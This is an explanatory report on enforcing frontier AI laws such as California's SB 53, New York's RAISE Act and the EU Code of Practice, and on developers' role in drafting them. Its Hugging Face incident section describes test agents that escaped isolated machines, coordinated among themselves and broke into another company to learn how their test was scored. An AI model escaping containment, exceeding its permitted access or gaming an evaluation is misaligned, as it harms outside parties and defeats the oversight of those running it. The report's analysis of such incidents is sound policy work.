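# How AI rules are enforced, and the role of frontier developers in drafting and implementing them

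## What it takes to enforce a rule on AI development

Enforcing a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) means getting the companies that build and release AI systems to do what a law, a code or a public pledge requires. The strictest recent rules concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to these companies, and in September 2026 six technology firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

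Frontier developers understand the technology better than the officials who are supposed to constrain them. Legislators therefore ask developers for advice on the wording of the rules, leave much of the detail to them, and rely on their reports to learn whether the rules work. Researchers disagree about how much of that dependence is sensible and how much is dangerous.

### The chain of enforcement

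An enforcer has five jobs. It must decide which companies the rule binds, obtain information about what they do, verify that information, establish that a company broke the rule, and then either make the company correct the breach or punish it. Each job depends on the one before, so an enforcer with the power to fine companies cannot use it on breaches that it never discovers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a provision for most of these jobs. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly usable model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. They must write and publish a safety framework that states which risks they test for, the level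 of risk at which they act, and what they then do. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents.

Verification gets less attention. SB 53 gives no state agency a right to inspect a model. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects certain employees who report dangers, and obliges large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out the Act, describes this more generously, saying that the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". On the text of the Act alone, most of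 that verification starts from documents the companies write themselves.

A large developer breaks the Act if, for instance, it withholds a required document or fails to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can then take it to court.

### Three kinds of rule

How hard the five jobs are depends on what the rule requires. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules into three types by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Technology-based rules prescribe steps, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. Performance-based rules require an outcome, such as a limit on the chimney's emissions, and let the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records.

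A rule that a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon could be written as prescribed steps, such as leaving certain virology papers out of the training data or running a specified filter that blocks questions about making pathogens more dangerous. The enforcer would then need to see the data inventory, or the filter's settings and logs. It could check these without assessing how dangerous the model is. That makes the check easier but less informative, because the model might piece together the missing knowledge from other material even if the developer complies fully.

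If the demand is written as a required outcome, it stays as it is, and the enforcer has to find out what the model can do. Rather than wait for an attack, testers must ask the model the questions an attacker would ask and try to get round its refusals. Biologists must then judge the answers and how much they add, since much of biology is already in libraries. SB 53 makes the same allowance. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Even if the tests find nothing dangerous, there may be ways to get round the refusals that the testers didn't think of.

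A rule that requires a process would have the developer set in advance a level of biological capability that calls for action, test each model against it, and record which safeguards follow. The enforcer has to see the plan, the test records and the decisions, and check that they agree. Inspecting these documents is far easier than measuring a model's capability. But a weak plan that is followed exactly will pass unless someone also judges the plan itself.

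SB 53 is mostly this kind of management rule. It requires developers to have a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", and to follow it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one route to that risk, but the Act doesn't forbid a model to give such help.

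Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule should depend on how much it costs a government to measure the outcome, and on how similar the regulated firms are, to each other and over time. They favour outcome rules where measurement is cheap, because these let firms pick the least costly way to comply, and prescribed steps where firms are similar and their technology is stable. The case for management rules is strongest where the outcome is hard to measure and no single method suits every firm for long.

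Meat inspection is one example. US inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points at which to control them, set a limit for each point and record the results. The plants choose their own limits and don't need prior approval for their plans, but inspectors can read the plans and all the records and take their own samples.

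Frontier AI seems to belong in the same category. Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, and even if the few frontier developers work in broadly similar ways, their methods keep changing. But California has no equivalent of the inspector's own sample.

Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of management rules only as potential. Firms will not carry out costly plans in the public interest unless the regulator can make them, and "good management" is an ambiguous standard to enforce. Another of their cases, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, requires firms to plan reductions but not to follow the plans, which are not public. SB 53 is stricter on both points. Large developers must comply with their frameworks and publish them, though they can make redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security.

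### The main instruments

The EU AI Act contains rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office does the enforcement work, which can include evaluating models. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for SB 53.

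New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The Senate's statement of intent repeats California's almost word for word, including the admission that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

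New York differs in having a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules. Large developers must pay a share of the office's cost and file a statement with the department identifying the company and, if it is closely held, its owners, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. These filings give the state a list of companies that accept that the Act binds them. California's law does not provide for such a list.

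Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, contrasts this with Washington, where none of several bipartisan bills to impose binding duties has become law and the administration has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord).

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Binding? | Start |
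|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters | European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
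| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | State of Illinois | Yes | Audits from 2028 |
| The Accord | The six companies that signed it | No one, in law | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The test machines were supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model built only for internal use. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI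 has since released, also took part.

Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

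The main break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, reported it to law enforcement, and made it public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company still did not know whose model had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July an internal alert set off an investigation at OpenAI. On 20 July the investigators connected OpenAI's own agents to the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

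An OpenAI team had already seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

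The account of the incident changed between July and August. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, in July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true but incomplete, because the August timeline dates the discovery to three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI also wrote in July that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions, whereas METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

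### Why AI is hard to police

A frontier developer knows much more about its model than a regulator does, a situation economists call information asymmetry. The regulator relies on the developer to disclose what went into the model, what its tests found and which results worried its staff. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms have little motive to reveal such knowledge. Governments can try to hire their own experts, but the pool is small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie guide to SB 53, one has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services and two to frontier developers, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

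The July incident shows that the developer may not know either. For about a week, Hugging Face knew of the attack but had not identified the attacker, and OpenAI had not noticed the attack even though it held the attacker's records. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident once it has discovered one, so under that wording a company with poor monitoring has less to report.

Investigators need access to a company to check its account, and so far companies have tended to set the terms. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They said that no redaction mattered to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they found OpenAI forthcoming. An authority investigating a company that expects a penalty could hardly count on the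 same cooperation.

The speed of AI development also makes rules hard to enforce. Developers replace or alter their models within months, so an authority may finish testing a model after its developer has replaced it, and a legal definition of "frontier" can become outdated just as quickly. SB 53 has the California Department of Technology review its definitions every year, with a preference for ones that outsiders can verify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed in the meantime. They propose using the first laws mainly to produce evidence for later ones. This is reasonable if the harms in the interval stay small, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

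Much AI development also happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. A food inspector can buy the product in a shop, but outsiders cannot examine a model that never leaves the company, and the model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report on a model when it makes the model available to others. For internal use, a large developer must cover the risks in its framework and send summaries to the state. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

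An AI model is difficult to correct or withdraw once it has been copied, because anyone with suitable computers and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run it. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model, which it could do because it held the weights. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are openly available, after the safety filters on commercial models had blocked the work. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where the model's maker could not watch or interfere. That was a good use of an open model, but someone who stole a model's weights could run it just as freely. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. If that protection fails, an order to withdraw the model will bind the developer but will not stop the thief from running the stolen copy.

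## How frontier developers take part in writing the rules

Frontier developers have contributed to most of the rules that now bind them. They commented on successive drafts of the EU's code and lobbied on California's bills, and one has written a federal bill. Several laws also require each developer to write the safety framework it must then follow, so a company can shape its own duties without dealing with legislators.

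### Negotiating the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act states the duties of model providers in broad terms. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation has to be. It left such details to a Code of Practice and allowed the AI Office to invite providers to help draft it. If no adequate code existed by August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules instead.

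The AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them researchers, to write the text instead of the providers. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process when it opened on 30 September 2024, including developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and campaigners. They divided into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

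In each round of drafting, the chairs published a draft, participants commented in writing and in working-group meetings, and the chairs revised it. The AI Office also invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was addressed to them. Drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final Code followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

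The list of risks that a provider must assess became shorter during drafting. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In the March draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers should merely consider. The final Code lists four for every frontier model and no longer lists discrimination or automated AI research separately.

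The final Code also requires providers to use outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The drafts do not attribute changes to particular participants, so it is hard to tell from them which changes the developers won.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the Code by the start of August 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

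Meta still has to obey the Act. Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code, and under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines the AI Office then focuses on whether the company follows it. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

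### Lobbying on California's SB 53

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that failed. SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year and to keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several, including a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to work out a different approach.

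Wiener built SB 53 around disclosure. The bill did not ban the release of dangerous models or impose a shutdown duty. For part of the summer of 2025 it still required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in early September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

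Anthropic endorsed the bill that same month, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. In its endorsement, Anthropic pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published similar safety documents voluntarily, but argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might be tempted to cut back on them.

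In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law, SB 53, allows this kind of substitution only for incident reports, and only where the state's Office of Emergency Services has recognised a federal standard as equivalent. Press accounts differ on OpenAI's earlier stance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the company opposed SB 53, while Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047.

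On 21 August 2026, a year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The Hugging Face attack had not triggered any of the law's disclosure duties, according to a Politico report that Constantin cites. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits what OpenAI's agents had done in July. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

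The monitoring request addresses a gap in SB 53, which covers only incidents that a developer discovers. But the proposed definition is narrow and might exclude an agent that escaped its test environment and did damage without accessing anyone's confidential data.

OpenAI also changed its position on audits. On 9 September 2026, it backed four California bills, The Business Times reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Newsom signed two of them that day, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. OpenAI said it had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in model capabilities.

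### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic's representatives had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented proposals the company had published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the rules apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes the bill's coverage tests from those June proposals, so the figures in the bill itself may differ. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and matches the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The research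 budget test would cover a well-funded developer that has little to sell yet, which California's revenue test would not count as large.

Under the draft bill, covered developers would test their models, write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each company and its models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department.

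Only a court could then halt the model. The department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order, and several things would have to be true:

- The model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

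No other federal agency or official could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which uses them to identify the "foreseeable and material" risks a developer must plan for. The draft instead uses them as a condition for stopping a model, and the government would also have to show that the risk was imminent.

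The June proposals had offered lawmakers more ways to stop a model. Under one option, an agency could seek to ban a developer from releasing further models if it had not published its reports, or if its evaluator had lacked the time or access to do the job properly. Anthropic also suggested temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. As described in press accounts, the October draft does not make a missing report or a rushed evaluation grounds for halting a model.

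Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Those are the main subjects of the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, this conflicts with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

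Whether the two conflict depends on how strong the draft is. In June Anthropic accepted that Congress could override state rules on frontier testing and related reporting, but only if the federal law was at least as rigorous as the strongest measures Anthropic had proposed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House.

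On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further rules in a text he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline has five rules. Developers would assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees.

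Amodei's fourth rule is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successors. The last would let the government block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, adds that Amodei now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. His company's draft from six weeks earlier would have displaced the state rules. Anthropic also plans to try out its own waiting period of only 14 days.

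Developers also work on bills that others have written. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been preparing one on catastrophic AI risks, and Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the text before its publication. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a claim by Punchbowl's unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. If that is right, a developer can delay a bill by withholding its support, but the claim is second-hand and does not identify the disputed clauses.

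### OpenAI's proposals for national rules

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in a commentary with the same title. Much of OpenAI's plan resembles Anthropic's. Developers would assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and admit outside assessors.

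The two companies differed most on who could stop a release. OpenAI wanted the most capable models to undergo a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. In Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could not block a model either, but their findings could lead to a court order.

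OpenAI also divided the outside checks between auditors and assessors. An auditor would check each year whether a large developer complied with the rules, including its own framework. Assessors certified by CAISI would examine the technology itself, giving priority to security, powerful models in internal use, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. There is no settled way to measure that progress, and OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods with frontier developers, academics and other agencies. The companies would therefore help design the methods used to assess their own work.

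Like Anthropic in October, OpenAI wanted the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Until Congress acted, it favoured what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt for the whole country. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said the state laws should all include a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned states against adding much else. In his view, highly technical reviews and national security decisions belong to federal experts who can work closely with the companies' teams.

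OpenAI asked for more regulation as the year went on. The June plan limited incident reports to deployed models, which would have left out the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's August request to California went beyond that limit. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. This could mean that developers must pass a test or only that they must take one, which is all OpenAI had wanted in June.

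On 30 November, hours after Amodei's text, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in an essay for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Such limits would restrict the technology itself, whereas OpenAI's June plan mostly covered testing and disclosure.

### Laws that leave the content to the company

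Developers still influence the rules after a bill becomes law. SB 53 lists the subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but the developer decides what to write about each.

Suppose one developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and another's requires them only once the model can help a trained biologist do so. Each company complies if it keeps to its own threshold, so the same conduct could be lawful at one and a breach at the other. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

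Frontier developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments they would write one. California then made this a legal requirement, New York copied it, and the EU Code contains a version of it. Under the Code, signatories with frontier models write a framework and give it to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

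The developers' federal proposals would still let companies initially choose their own tests and safeguards. Anthropic's June paper proposes requiring a company to name a responsible officer, explain changes to its framework and certify each year that it has complied, with penalties for material misrepresentation. An outside evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the risks correctly.

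### Who else takes part

Federal officials consult much the same companies. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration discussed its draft rules for voluntary testing of frontier models with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took part as a supplier to the others. The Wall Street Journal expected the rules to exempt American models with openly available weights.

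Companies that depend on AI have also begun to organise. In July Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, started recruiting companies to an enlarged Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reported that the effort had reached more than 40 companies in fields such as finance, energy, water and aviation. They would share information about AI risks and work with the administration on safeguards.

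JPMorgan also belongs to America's AI Deployer Council, which launched on 19 November 2026 with a more direct interest in legislation. The other six members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter quoted in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026), the members complain that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy.

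As an example, John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the model, even though those businesses may have to deal with the consequences. Anthropic's June proposals would not change that. Incident reports would go to federal agencies and national laboratories, and the information would be exempt from public records laws, but developers would have no duty to inform customers.

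Bailey also worried about a sudden shutdown. If a developer or an authority switches off a model after an incident, a company that has built it into a critical system could face new dangers. The council's members therefore have a stake in how quickly anyone can halt a model and how much warning they would get.

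## Arguments for and against giving developers a hand in the rules

Developers can take part in rule-making in three ways. They can supply information, such as how long a safety test takes. They can draft text, as Anthropic did with its federal bill. They can also make decisions, as under SB 53, where each company sets the level of risk at which it will act. Most of the arguments for involving developers support listening to them, and letting them draft or decide needs more justification.

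### The case for involvement

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for giving developers a hand in the rules. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The group proposed that developers try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. Practices that worked could become shared standards and, eventually, legal requirements. But the group also wrote that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models, and that governments would have to make companies comply.

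One argument for involving developers is that rules work only if the people writing them understand what they are regulating, and developers understand frontier models better than anyone in government. Both premises are hard to dispute, but they could mean either that governments need developers' information or that developers should help write the rules. A tax authority needs a company's accounts but doesn't let the company write the tax code. Governments can also compel companies to hand over information, though only if officials know what to ask for. In June 2026, no outsider could have asked OpenAI why its agents were reaching the internet during tests, because no outsider knew that they were.

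Companies may also volunteer less information than the argument assumes. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments that US federal agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study would miss a company's account of its own unpublished tests, and its "business" category covers far more than frontier developers. Still, an agency looking for published research on AI seems to have better places to find it than companies' comments.

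Developers can also say what is feasible. If a rule demands the impossible, companies will break it or abandon useful work to satisfy it. Developers know what their tools can do and what a test costs, so legislators should ask them before settling on a requirement. But a company has a reason to call a requirement impossible when it is only expensive. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where officials tend to lose.

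Officials can check some of these claims without matching the company's expertise. For example, a company's claim that something is impossible is false if another developer already does it. The EU Code also requires providers to search for evaluators before they can skip outside evaluation on the grounds that nobody is qualified to do it.

Another argument for involving developers is speed, since they replace models faster than legislatures usually amend laws. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature government action could lock in poor rules, and they wanted standards that could keep pace with the technology. Developers can update details kept in their own documents as soon as a new danger appears.

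Developers who can update rules quickly can weaken them just as quickly. Negotiating with developers also takes time. The EU Code took more than nine months, with developers closely involved, and came out late. Keeping the details out of the statute makes a rule quick to revise, and a public body can write those details too, as New York's new office will have the power to do.

The remaining argument is that firms comply more willingly with rules they helped to shape, because they are more likely to think those rules reasonable. A regulator that involves firms should therefore have to force compliance less often. Coglianese and Lazer make a version of this argument about the plans that firms write for themselves.

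The EU Code offers little support for the argument that developers comply more readily with rules they helped draft. Meta could comment on the drafts and then refused to sign, though one refusal doesn't prove much, and signing is not the same as complying. A more serious problem is that a company may comply readily because it kept the rule close to what it was already doing, in which case high compliance would not make anyone safer.

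### The case against

Developers earn money by releasing models, and most safety rules delay a release or make it more expensive. Their advice will therefore tend to favour rules that cost them little, even if the people giving it are honest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this problem because the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It adds that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to dominant companies that are "not disinterested".

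The other parties have interests too. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists educators, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry among the groups whose income AI may threaten, and who could try to sway a central regulator. Ball has since joined OpenAI, though that doesn't invalidate his argument. Excluding developers isn't enough to get officials neutral advice, but officials can avoid depending on any one party.

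Another objection is that large developers may ask for strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law and is investigating several AI companies. CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that on 15 September 2026 he said companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat".

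Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name a company. But days earlier Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development and for permission for rivals to coordinate it, which he described as a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

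The argument that regulation protects established developers from competition applies to some rules more than others. SB 53's revenue test spares most newcomers its heavier duties. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would be harder on them. A joint slowdown might be too, because it could freeze the leaders' position, as White House adviser David Sacks and investor Bill Gurley have argued, according to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

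In August, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious". He thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling and saw greater risks in the supply of chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His comments suggest that existing rules had not closed the market, though they don't refute his September warning, which was about rules that companies were still asking for.

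Experts on AI policy seem to have worried less about moats. Only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024 touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee thought that developers weren't yet seeking moats because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Olson reported that by September 2026 observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion in a stock market listing.

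Companies can also try to stop a rule that would cost them money by accusing others of building moats. A post on the forum LessWrong calls this *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues also question whether such accusations are sincere when they come from companies that would benefit from being believed. It is therefore worth asking what the rule would cost a smaller developer, whoever makes the accusation.

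Most of the experts in the interview study feared that rules would be weak or absent. If developers help to write the first law, they may turn their current practices into the legal standard, and legislators may leave it unchanged for years. The same former congressional staffer said that large companies might want this, because it would spare them new compliance costs while forcing competitors to match their practices.

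SB 53 fits that description fairly well, since it made the leading developers' existing practice compulsory. But a minimum set at that level also stops developers from weakening their practices, as Anthropic argued, and does harm mainly if it prevents stricter rules. Federal bills that override state law therefore matter a great deal, because any weakness in them would apply across the country.

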